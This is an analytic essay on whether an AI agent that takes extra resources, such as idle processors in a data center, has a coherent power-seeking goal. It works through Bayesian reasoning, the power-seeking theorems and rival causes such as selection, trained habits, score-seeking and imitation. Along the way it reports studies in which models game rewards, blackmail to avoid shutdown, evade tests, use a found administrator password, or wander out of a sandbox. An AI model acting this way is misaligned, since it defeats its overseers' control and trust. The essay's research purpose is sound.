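Seeing "right" favors the optimizer over the coin-flipper by 1.5 to 1, but it favors the rule-follower over the optimizer by 1 to 0.75. The theorem holds in both cases, but it gives only the optimizer's 3/4 probability of "right". The observer has to get the probability for each rival from somewhere else.

More forks don't necessarily help. Suppose the agent comes to ten forks, each with new outcomes and freshly drawn rewards, and goes right every time. The probability of this is about 5.6% for an optimizer, about 0.1% for a coin-flipper, and 100% for the rule-follower. This evidence favors the optimizer over the coin-flipper by about 58 to 1, and the rule-follower over the optimizer by about 18 to 1. It is fair to object that "go right" is a rule made up to suit the evidence. If "go left" was just as plausible a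 rule beforehand, the rule-followers' advantage halves to about 9 to 1. The evidence still favors them because an optimizer goes left whenever the thing it wants is on the left, which should happen at about one fork in four with these rewards.

The argument so far assumes new rewards at every fork. An agent with one coherent goal, such as owning as many processors as possible, would go right ten times out of ten if the processors were always on the right. That hypothesis fits the agent's choices as well as the fixed rule does, but it is a guess about what this particular agent wants, and a theorem about most reward functions doesn't support it.

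Even if an observer knows that the agent is an optimizer, they learn little about its goal from seeing it go right. They can rule out A as its favorite outcome, but B, C and D are equally likely. This follows from instrumental convergence, because if nearly every goal calls for processors, then claiming processors is weak evidence for any particular goal.

### Satisficers, minimizers and random destinations

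So far the optimizer has beaten only the coin-flipper, which is a weak rival. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that many agents that don't optimize also tend to seek power, which makes them much closer rivals.

A satisficer is an agent that settles for anything good enough. At the fork, it sets a threshold and picks at random among the outcomes whose rewards exceed it, or among all four if none does. It looks only at the rewards, and you drew all four the same way, so it can't favor any outcome on average. It picks each with probability 1/4 and goes right three times in four, exactly as often as the optimizer. The same reasoning covers an agent that seeks the worst outcome and one that ignores the rewards and picks a destination at random. Seeing an agent go right therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the optimizer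 and any of these agents.

Turner and Tadepalli call the property behind this *retargetability*. A decision procedure that takes some setting as input, such as a utility function, is retargetable from left to right if, whenever a setting makes the procedure favor left, shuffling that setting can make it favor right. If *n* different shuffles do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead right as lead left. In the fork, *n* is 3. They prove that every procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the outcomes is retargetable from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger set that contains copies of it. The fixed rule "go left" isn't retargetable to the right, because no shuffle changes what it does. The rule "go right" meets the definition trivially, because no setting makes it favor left, so the result covers even an agent that follows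 this rule.

Picking a destination at random is very different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to the difference between driving to a random address and turning the steering wheel at random. Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must get past deadly traps to leave the first room. Far more screens are possible outside that room than inside it, so an agent that goes to a randomly chosen reachable screen will nearly always leave. DQN, an early learning algorithm, couldn't find the way out whatever its designers rewarded, so it wasn't retargetable away from the first room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far better than DQN.

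An agent that leaves the room has therefore shown enough competence to reach places that random button presses hardly ever would. Its success doesn't establish whether it is maximizing anything, and is no evidence that it prefers the screen it reached to the others.

Trained agents call for further caution because each policy that training produces could be a fixed habit, even if the training process is retargetable. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, retargetability is a property of the training process, and seeking power is a property of the resulting policy. Developers who change the reward can get a different policy, and under most rewards they may get one that gathers resources. The result relates what goes into training to what the trained agent does, so it would hold even if no agent represented or compared outcomes.

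### A utility function of what?

A popular version of the argument doesn't start with a goal at all. It has two halves:

1. Whatever an agent does, it behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function.
2. Agents that maximize almost any utility function gather resources.

Together these claims seem to show that every capable agent has a reason to gather resources, so an observer who sees an agent doing so takes it as evidence for the theory. Omohundro argues the first half more carefully, claiming that an agent that doesn't behave like an expected utility maximizer is open to exploitation and will want to repair itself. Thornley's criticism of such arguments applies to that version. The popular version has a different problem, because "utility function" changes its meaning between the two halves.

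The first half is true of all behavior only if the utility function may depend on the whole history of the agent's actions, as in Shah's construction. The second half relies on counting arguments like the one for the fork, in which utility depends on outcomes. To see how much this matters, add some buttons to the fork. After going left or right, the agent gets five turns, and in each turn it presses one of three buttons. If it went right, the buttons work, and a screen shows B, C or D according to the one it has just pressed. If it went left, the buttons do nothing and the screen always shows A. Then draw a random utility for each item on one of three lists:

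| What gets a utility | Items available on the left | Items available on the right | Maximizers that go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| The sequence of five screens | 1 | 243 | 99.6% |
| The sequence of button presses | 243 | 243 | 50% |

If utilities are assigned to sequences of screens, nearly every maximizer goes right, because almost all the possible sequences are there. This preference disappears if utilities are assigned to sequences of button presses, because an agent can want to press even buttons that do nothing. Pressing the first button five times on the left is as likely to be its favorite sequence as any sequence on the right. These maximizers therefore go right exactly as often as coin-flippers do, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1.

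Turner worked through a similar case, with an agent that changes the pixels in a webcam image and "dies" if it picks the wrong pixel first. He found the same pattern, with strong convergence when utility depends on the history of observations, moderate convergence when reward depends on the current state, and none when utility depends on both actions and observations in an environment without randomness. He concluded that optimal behavior in the last case will tend to look like random twitching, much like that of Shah's robot.

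Utilities on actions can even make dying the more likely choice. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the character in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible first moves and will die unless it moves down. If each move gets an independent random reward, four in five agents will pick a move other than down and die. If the rewards are instead assigned to where the character ends up, most agents will move down and live.

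You can repair the popular argument by using only utility functions of outcomes in both halves. But the first half is then no longer automatically true. It becomes a claim about how the agent works, which requires evidence. You might also repair the argument by giving simple utility functions more weight. Turner has suggested that most of the weight might then fall on functions that favor seeking power. He may be right, but that would still be an argument from utility functions to behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that using simplicity to infer utility functions from behavior also requires assuming that the agent is good at getting what it wants.

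### What Turner now thinks the theorems are about

Turner and Ngo once argued online about whether optimal policies were worth studying. Ngo thought they were a poor guide to anything real. He pointed out that the optimal policy for a human would presumably involve the best possible arrangement of neurons, with vast knowledge from birth, and that this doesn't help predict what people do. He also thought that a randomly initialized network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never form anything you could call a goal. Turner replied that optimal agents were a simplified problem, like the physicist's spherical cow, and that it made sense to solve it first.

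He later added a note that Ngo had been very right and he himself had been very wrong. He still thinks the theorems are interesting, but he now reads them as results about utility functions inside an agent, defined over whatever concepts the agent plans with, rather than about optimal policies for a reward function.

The change follows from how he came to see reward. Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote that reward changes a network during training, and so affects its later behavior, but doesn't ensure that the network will try to obtain reward in new situations. If that's right, you can't learn a trained agent's goals by reading the reward function its developers used, and a theorem about optimal policies for that function may not apply to the agent.

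On Turner's later reading, the theorems apply to an agent that has utilities for outcomes and uses them to choose plans. To apply the theorems to the data center agent, an observer must first establish that it is such an agent, which is the conclusion the observer was trying to reach.

### How far the forward argument reaches

None of this makes the forward argument wrong. Tarsney gives it qualified support without relying on Turner's setting. His agents face a decision tree that ends in one of finitely many outcomes, and they can have any utility function that doesn't rate all outcomes the same. To represent ignorance about an agent's goals, he draws its utility function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and rules out none of these functions. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

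The conclusion depends on how much wider the range is. Suppose one option offers every lottery that another offers, plus some others. A random agent is then more likely to take the first option, but it won't always do so, because it may not prefer any of the extra lotteries. If the first option instead extends the range in every direction, so that the agent can improve slightly, by its own preferences, on whatever it could do before, then practically every agent will take it, even at a small risk of a bad outcome. Tarsney thinks money, energy and computing power come close to this, though he admits that it takes "quite a bit of idealization" to suppose that they help with literally any end.

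This is as strong as a forward result can be, since the maximizer acquires the resource with probability 1. But a rule-follower that always takes the resource also acquires it with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the acquisition doesn't help distinguish the two. The result does imply that an agent that turns down a free gain of this kind isn't an expected utility maximizer with goals for those outcomes. Real gains are rarely free, though, and an agent that leaves idle processors alone may just be worried about how the operator would react.

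Most real choices involve a trade-off, and Tarsney's support does not extend to them. He proves that no ranking of all possible options by power can predict, for every pair, which one a random agent is at least as likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent eliminate any outcome it likes, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each.

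| The agent's utilities | Expected utility of eliminating one outcome | Expected utility of boosting one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the other three 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the other three 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. In a data center, the first might spend its budget on backups and the second on processors. Neither option offers more power to both agents, and you can't predict which one a random agent will choose without knowing how often each kind of agent occurs.

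Tarsney expects the forward argument to predict best when an agent has a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any maximizer would find that attractive. He thinks the argument may not predict much in a world where even the most powerful agents have rivals and where seeking power requires sacrifices and carries risks. Claiming a few idle processors is surely closer to the second situation.

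### Is even the forward argument too weak?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects to an unstated step in the usual statement of instrumental convergence. Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals (which Thorstad calls Goal Realization) to the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue them (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad denies that the second follows from the first. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents have several goals at once, and a means that serves one may conflict with another.

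His main target is the even stronger claim that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He accepts that developers sometimes reward the wrong thing and that goals can carry over badly from training to new situations, but he doubts that such errors will be as large as this claim requires. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can answer an ethical question correctly and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

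Thorstad's objections to the theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* are stronger. He first points out that the theorem supports a tendency to avoid shutdown. This would help explain why an agent that wanted to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to.

Next, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, which he calls Dreamland. Agents there might do nothing but count sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. You can do the same to the fork by dividing outcome A into nine versions that differ only in how many sheep the agent counts, and giving each its own random reward. With nine outcomes on the left and three on the right, three quarters of optimizers go left. Now seeing an agent go right favors the coin-flipper over the optimizer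 by 2 to 1, even though the only change is how finely the outcomes are divided.

A natural reply is that the nine versions should have nearly the same reward, because no sensible agent would care how many sheep it counted. Thorstad agrees. This reply relies on knowledge of what agents are likely to value rather than on counting shuffles. The same knowledge might also show that an agent is likely to value being shut down when people ask.

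Thorstad illustrates this point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a man who would rather rob her. If you add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of shuffling the values produce a man who prefers some crime. This doesn't show that Thorstad narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because his upbringing didn't form his values by shuffling them, and training doesn't form an agent's values that way either.

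"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", which proved the theorem, partly anticipated this. It noted that some shuffles may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful ways of seeking power. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, but he adds that precise odds may matter less than they seem to. He writes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

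That is a good reason to take precautions before anyone has built such an agent. An observer who already has an agent and its logs faces a different problem, which Thorstad's objection makes harder. The 3/4 in the fork came from treating all shuffles as equally likely. For a trained agent, the corresponding figure depends on which goals, if any, its training tends to produce, so we can't find it by counting outcomes.

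## What besides a coherent goal makes an agent acquire resources?

To weigh the data center agent's nine claims, an observer needs to know how likely they would be if the agent had no coherent goal. That depends on what else makes agents take resources. At least seven other causes can lead an agent to do so: selection among copies or designs, habits reinforced in training, score-seeking, imitation of human text, the demands of a single task, undirected exploration, and ability alone. Several can operate at once, some of them alongside a goal.

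### Selection among copies and designs

Suppose the company tests twenty versions of its agent every month, keeps the five that finish the most jobs, and builds the next twenty from those. Versions that take over idle processors finish more jobs, so after a year nearly every version will take them over, although nobody asked for this and no version needed to have it as a goal.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects this to happen on a large scale. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents can meet the second condition without reproducing, because developers reuse old code and training data and imitate successful competitors. He compares this to web browsers, where even Chrome's rivals now copy it. He expects power-seeking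 to be among the traits that spread, because an agent with more influence and resources does its creator's work better, so more people adopt it.

Hendrycks calls such agents selfish, meaning only that their behavior helps them spread, often at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it and become the fluke's next host. The fluke doesn't plan this, and Hendrycks writes that AIs likewise "need not intend to maximize their fitness". His forecast rests on general principles and invented stories about companies, so it may be wrong about how strong selection will be, but the mechanism is well established, including in software.

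Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray put a self-copying program, 80 instructions long, into Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. Programs of 45 instructions soon evolved that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbor's code instead. Later, other programs evolved that exploited these parasites. When a parasite ran their code, it ended up spending its own processor time copying them. These later programs took processor time that belonged to others, as the data center agent might, without any model of the world to plan with.

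In a similar system called Avida, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to prevent programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He ran each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because some programs evolved not to copy themselves when they received the test inputs. Someone who saw only this behavior might have called it deception.

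### Growth without coherence

Selection for growth need not be selection for coherence. Suppose that two types of agent start with equal numbers. Type R claims processors and uses them to run more copies of itself, so it grows by 20% a round, but it chooses inconsistently in everything else. It pays to convert files from one format to a second, then to a third, then back to the first. Type M is a consistent maximizer of something else, such as the number of invoices reconciled, and grows by 10% a round because satisfied customers order more copies. After 50 rounds R outnumbers M by

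(1.20 / 1.10)⁵⁰ ≈ 78 to 1.

If you pick a copy at random, the probability that it is a consistent maximizer has fallen from 50% to about 1.3%.

Now suppose that consistency helps M grow. M doesn't waste money on circular conversions, and it works out that more copies of itself could reconcile more invoices, so it grows by 25% a round. The result reverses:

| M's growth per round | R's growth per round | Ratio after 50 rounds |
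|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 78 R to 1 M |
| 19% | 20% | 1.5 R to 1 M |
| 25% | 20% | 7.7 M to 1 R |

In both the first and last rows, an observer sees a fast-growing population of agents taking up more and more processors. The observer can infer from the growth that the most common type has an advantage in growing, but not what causes that advantage. In one row the cause is a single tendency in an otherwise muddled agent, and in the other it is consistent pursuit of a goal.

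Competition may well reward consistency, as Grace's argument for a pressure toward coherence implies. But in this example, consistency has to add more than ten percentage points to M's growth before M overtakes R. If it adds nine, R is still ahead after 50 rounds and its lead keeps widening. How much inconsistency harms an agent depends on its surroundings. If processors are cheap and nobody sells it bad trades, the harm may be small.

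The general rule is an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe how traits change in a population. Give each agent a score *s* for some trait, and let ω be the agent's growth factor divided by the population's average growth factor. The change in the average trait over one round is

ΔT = Cov(ω, *s*) + E[ω Δ*s*].

The first term, the covariance between growth and the trait, measures selection. The second measures how the agents themselves change, and it is zero if each keeps its trait. If R scores 1 and M scores 0, then in the first round of the original example ω is 1.20/1.15 for R and 1.10/1.15 for M. The covariance is about 0.022, so R's share rises from 50% to 52.2%. No term in the equation represents a goal, and the covariance is the same whether the trait causes the growth or merely accompanies it.

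### When selection favors inconsistency

Selection can even favor random choices. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) applies a model by Brennan and Lo to AI agents, in which selection favors whatever behavior maximizes a population's long-run growth. All copies of an agent face the same conditions at the same time, so if they all make the same wrong choice, none survives. Choosing at random can lead some copies to choose correctly and survive.

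To see what follows, suppose that in 90% of rounds the company keeps the copies that claimed idle processors, because they finished sooner. In the other 10% it carries out an audit and keeps only the copies that left the processors alone. It replaces each copy it keeps with two new ones. A version that always claims processors doubles in every ordinary round and disappears at the first audit. If each copy instead claims them with probability *f*, a large population grows by a factor of 2*f* in an ordinary round and 2(1 − *f*) in an audit. Its long-run growth factor per round is

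2 · *f*⁰·⁹ · (1 − *f*)⁰·¹,

which is largest at *f* = 0.9 and comes to about 1.44. So the version that grows fastest claims processors at random in nine cases out of ten, just as often as the data center agent did.

A copy that wanted only to survive the current round would do better to always claim processors, which would give it a 90% chance of surviving rather than 82%. Selection therefore favors behavior that an individual copy would not choose for the sake of its own survival.

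Selection can also leave an observer with almost no evidence. If the company discards every version that doesn't claim processors, all the survivors claim them, whether out of habit or for a goal, so the likelihood ratio of a claim is 1. The probability that a survivor has a goal then depends on how often development produces each kind of agent and how well each kind does in the selection. If selection explains the data center agent's behavior, the agent should claim processors in conditions like those under which the company chose its predecessors. If the company starts rewarding restraint, later versions may change, but this one won't change for that reason.

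### When evolved things count as agents

Perhaps a version of the agent has the goal of growing even if its individual copies don't. Biologists similarly often treat an organism as if it were an agent pursuing survival or reproduction, and its traits as strategies for achieving that goal. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls this "agential thinking" and asks in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* whether it is justified.

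Okasha's main condition, which he calls unity of purpose, is that an organism's traits must contribute to a single overall goal, usually enhancing its fitness. Organisms generally meet this condition better than genes or groups do, but conflicts within an organism can break down its unity. *How many ways can you die?* explains, in discussing Okasha's view, that some traits evolve neutrally and others benefit a part of the organism, such as a gene. In mice, for example, one stretch of DNA gets into far more than half of a male's sperm, although males that inherit it from both parents are sterile or die before birth.

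Type R lacks unity of purpose. It claims processors and makes copies, which both contribute to growth, but it squanders resources in its other choices. The nine processor claims in the data center logs can't establish unity of purpose, because they are all instances of one trait. An observer would want to know whether the agent's other habits, such as how it spends its budget or what it does with processors after a job, serve the same end.

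The biologist Gardner (2019) objects that Okasha concentrates on how well the concept of agency describes organisms. He thinks what matters in science is whether the concept helps people form testable hypotheses. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, add that goal-based explanations can be shorter than step-by-step ones and take less computation.

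I think Gardner is right about biology, but biologists know from the theory of natural selection which goal to try first. They can ask what would help a plant reproduce, predict that it will close the pores in its leaves during a drought, and check. The observer at the data center doesn't know why the company kept this version of its agent, and so has no such starting point. Even when the biologist's prediction succeeds, it doesn't imply that the plant represents reproduction or prefers it to anything.

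### Habits reinforced in training

Training also selects, but among the actions of a single model. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets the model attempt tasks many times and adjusts it to make the attempts that earned more reward more likely. Anything else those attempts have in common tends to become more likely too. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this "trait hitchhiking" and show that it follows Price's equation, with the model's possible outputs in place of a population of organisms.

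Suppose that early in training the data center agent claims idle processors in 20% of its attempts. It finishes the task in 90% of those attempts and 60% of the others, and it gets reward only for finishing. If each round of training weights the two kinds of attempt by their success rates, the share in which the agent claims processors rises to 27% after one round and about 94% after ten. Real training algorithms don't follow this rule exactly, but they would also make claiming more common. Training couldn't have reinforced claiming if the agent had never done it.

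Soubki and colleagues tested their equation on versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, that they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a remark that another person had suggested a particular answer, but the reward depended only on answering correctly. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every suggestion in a later test, where all the suggestions were wrong. When the training suggestions were right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than chance with four options, changing a wrong suggestion had almost no effect on the models' answers.

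Following suggestions helped in training when the suggestions were usually right. In a separate simulation, the researchers constructed a trait that had no effect on reward but occurred more often in good answers, and it still spread. They compare this to Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes, which he bred only for tameness but which developed floppy ears and spotted coats within a few generations.

A habit can look like a goal as long as the surroundings stay the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a real game-playing agent whose developers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned the rule "go right" instead of learning to look for the coin.

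If the data center agent acquires resources out of habit, we would expect it to claim them whenever the situation resembles the ones in training, such as when a status report lists idle processors. It may claim the processors even if the job is almost finished or can use only one processor at a time. It may also ignore an equally useful resource that never came up in training.

### What varied training favors

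Developers now train agents on many kinds of tasks, which may make habits less likely. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes a simulated agent that learned to find cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left at random. Then it headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. Finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. If the cheese had always been in the corner, training would not have pushed the agent past the second stage.

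The reason to expect this more widely is that varied training reinforces a general strategy more often than a specialized one. Say a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training. If all of them are video jobs, a trick that works only on video jobs gets as much reinforcement as a strategy that works everywhere. If the developer spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of job, each specialized trick gets ten rounds while the general strategy still gets 1,000. The general strategy can then become dominant even if it was much rarer at first. *Physics of RL* reaches this result in a toy mathematical model of reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about how to obtain reward. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant however rare it is at the start.

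Most discussion of which traits training favors is still qualitative. To make these arguments easier to test, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on several language models and training methods. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives another reason to expect a single goal. One goal that applies in every context is simpler than a long list of special tricks, and training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more situations.

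These arguments are probably the best reason to raise the starting odds that a modern agent has something like a coherent goal. But a strategy can work in every kind of job without being a goal. If extra processors usually help, varied training also reinforces the strategy "claim whatever is idle", because it works in video jobs, invoice jobs and all the others. Training favors a goal over this strategy only if it also includes enough cases where claiming idle processors is useless or harmful. Seeking reward also works in every kind of job, and an agent that does this has no need for processors once the grading is over.

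### Score-seeking

Score-seeking needs only a grader and a gap between what the grader measures and what people want. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four "vulnerability games", each with a loophole that lets a language model earn reward in an unintended way, such as by tampering with the reward or exploiting a rough measure of success. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

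Højmark and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning makes models favor their grader's preferences. They took versions of a model from different stages of training and trained each on synthetic documents saying that the grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as the users, preferred something else. Versions from later in training favored the grader's preference more. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and did not find the effect. So reinforcement learning doesn't always produce score-seeking, and the variety of the tasks may be one factor in whether it does.

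Score-seeking can also be limited to narrow circumstances. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of their model Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. This "Hacker Opus" cheated inventively on benchmarks, but it refused as the regular model did when an ordinary user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

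If the data center agent is like Hacker Opus, it claims processors when it expects a grade and a larger share of processors would improve that grade. The nine jobs may have all met these conditions while differing greatly in content. If the company starts grading jobs by how little computing power they use, the same agent has a reason to give processors back.

### Imitation of human text

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. In that text, people who run short of something usually look for more of it. System administrators borrow spare machines the night before a deadline, and computers in science fiction take over other computers. A model that continues a story about a busy data center may claim processors because such stories tend to go that way.

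There is good evidence that the text a model is trained on affects what it does, though it is hard to prove that a particular action came from a particular kind of text. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports on a study led by Chloe Li, in which two copies of a model learned the same preferences about cheese. One had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. Afterward, the first took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in fields such as art and fashion.

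The same team tested scenarios in which an agent learns that people are about to shut it down and can save itself through blackmail, espionage or copying out data. Training Qwen3-32B on documents that explained its intended values, before the usual training on examples, reduced its misconduct from 54% to 7%. Without those documents, models often cited self-preservation to justify their actions. Such reasoning seems to reflect an instrumental goal, but it may also be what a character in that position would typically say.

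Models can also pick up behavior from one another. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that committed blackmail in a contrived test. They traced the blackmail largely to the "teacher", another model whose answers this version had learned to imitate. Replacing the teacher's answers to one small set of prompts with a different teacher's removed the behavior, but leaving those prompts out of training did not.

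If imitation is the cause, whether the data center agent claims processors should depend on the role its instructions suggest. It might claim them if its job description calls it a resourceful engineer in a race against time, but not if it is called a junior clerk and given the same job. Its explanations would also fit the role, so they would be weak evidence about its goals.

### The demands of one task

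Some jobs need more resources than the agent has. Suppose the video archive requires 40 processor-hours of work, the deadline is four hours away, and the agent has eight processors. They can do only 32 processor-hours of work in that time, so the agent needs two more processors to finish. Claiming them may be against the rules, but the goal of finishing this job is enough to explain it.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) describes a task of this kind. A website for managing an online shop was modified so that an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do its assigned work. GPT-4o, when it could remember its previous step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 attempts. The agent couldn't do the job any other way, though a log entry showing an AI agent finding and using an administrator's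 password would alarm most people.

This explanation predicts that the data center agent's claims will match the shortfall in each job's allotment. The agent should claim two processors for the video job, then give them back or ignore them when it is done, and it should claim none for a job with a generous allotment. If the explanation is right and the agent claims processors in nine of ten jobs, then nine of the allotments were too small, which the operators can check. Claiming twenty processors when it needed two would count against this explanation, though an agent that was unsure how long the job would take might reasonably claim a few extra.

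### Undirected exploration

An agent that doesn't know what to do may act at random, and some of its actions will acquire resources. Suppose the data center's software has ten commands, one of which claims idle processors, and a confused agent issues 20 random commands in each job. The probability that it claims processors at least once in a job is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Over ten jobs, it would claim processors in nearly nine on average, about the same as in the logs.

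The difference would be easy to see in a full log, because this agent would use the other nine commands just as often, including the one that releases processors. It wouldn't be visible in a log of claims alone, like the data center's. Developers sometimes encourage exploration so that a model gathers varied experience to learn from, so exploring isn't necessarily a sign of confusion. The company Induction Labs reports in IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* that its model reached up to five times more diverse states when it chose what to explore than when it followed a fixed policy.

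Song and colleagues observed an agent wandering in a way that could be mistaken for an escape. They gave agents tasks on a copy of Reddit inside a closed test environment. In 40% of its attempts, the model Qwen2.5-32B instead went to external websites, such as the real Reddit. It visited a wide variety of irrelevant pages and did poorly on its tasks.

### Ability alone

Better agents tend to end up with more control over their surroundings, whatever they want. Song and colleagues measured this with *empowerment*, which is how much an agent's actions influence later states of its environment. The fork with three buttons gives a simple case. Suppose an agent presses a button at random. On the right, where each button brings up a different screen, knowing which one it pressed provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information about the next screen. On the left, where the buttons do nothing,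 it provides 0 bits. In general, the researchers define the empowerment of a policy π as

ℰ(π) = E[I(*a*; *s*\* | *s*)],

where *s* is the current state, *a* is the action, and *s*\* is the state a random number of steps later. I is the mutual information, the average amount that knowing the action helps predict *s*\* for someone who already knows *s*. The E averages over the states that the agent actually visits.

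Counting states is impractical with text because many sentences can describe the same state. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate empowerment from records of what agents observed and did, without any information about the agents' goals or rewards. In two simple puzzles where the researchers could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates closely matched the ranking of the true values, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94.

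They then compared empowerment with the agents' task performance. In the puzzles, the two rose and fell together. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a box-moving game, and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi. Across four models tested on realistic websites, empowerment and performance had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites. In a simulated airline's customer service, three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, in the same order as their performance.

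Ability and influence usually went together in these experiments, but there were exceptions. On the fourth website, an online shop, the relationship was flat, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting around the site. In a simulated retailer's customer service, the relationship was reversed. All three models failed at least 93% of those tasks, and the smaller ones invented a variety of invalid commands. The estimator counted the resulting variety of error messages as influence. When the researchers pooled the results from all four websites, the correlation was only 0.39.

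The researchers gave the agents their goals in the prompts and didn't measure whether any of them valued influence for its own sake or for later use. The results are what you would expect if more capable agents simply do more of what they set out to do. Ability can't explain why an agent that can claim processors does so instead of leaving them alone, but it can explain why one agent claims more than another. Neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-4o without its memory of the previous step managed to log in to the modified shop, but these failures weren't evidence of restraint.

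The same caution applies if the company replaces the language model inside its data center agent with a better one. Suppose the old model worked out how to claim idle processors in two of the ten jobs and claimed them both times, while the new one works it out in nine and claims them each time. The number of claims has more than quadrupled, but the agent's propensity to claim processors when it can is 100% with either model.

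## What evidence would separate a coherent goal from the other causes?

An observer can now put these rival causes into Bayes' rule. Let *G* be the hypothesis that the data center agent has a coherent long-range goal, and *E* the observation that it acquires more resources than it was given. In odds form, the rule is

P(*G* | *E*) / P(not *G* | *E*) = [P(*G*) / P(not *G*)] × [P(*E* | *G*) / P(*E* | not *G*)],

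where the last factor is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an observer takes the arguments about competition and varied training seriously, and so starts at 10% instead of the earlier 1 to 20. Suppose also that an agent with such a goal would acquire resources 95% of the time. The answer then depends entirely on the rivals:

| Chance of acquisition without a coherent goal | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a coherent goal afterward |
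|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.19 | 12% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 17% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 51% |
| 1% | 95 | 91% |

An agent without a coherent goal might plausibly claim idle processors that make its jobs finish sooner about 80% of the time, since habits, score-seeking and the needs of a job all lead agents to do so. Seeing an agent claim them would then raise the observer's estimate that it has a coherent goal from 10% to only 12%. Renting a server under a false name after its job was over would be stronger evidence, because few habits or job requirements would lead an agent to do that.

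### When only the striking cases get out

These figures assume that the observer sees a randomly chosen run. Suppose instead that a company runs its agent 200 times and somebody posts the most alarming log online. If an agent with a coherent goal does something alarming in half of its runs, and an agent without one does so in 2%, an alarming run picked at random would favor the goal by 25 to 1. But even without a goal, the chance of at least one alarming log in 200 runs is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, so the posted log has a likelihood ratio of only 1.02. An observer who initially gives a coherent goal a 10% probability and treats the posted log as a random pick would raise that probability to 74%, when it should stay at about 10%.

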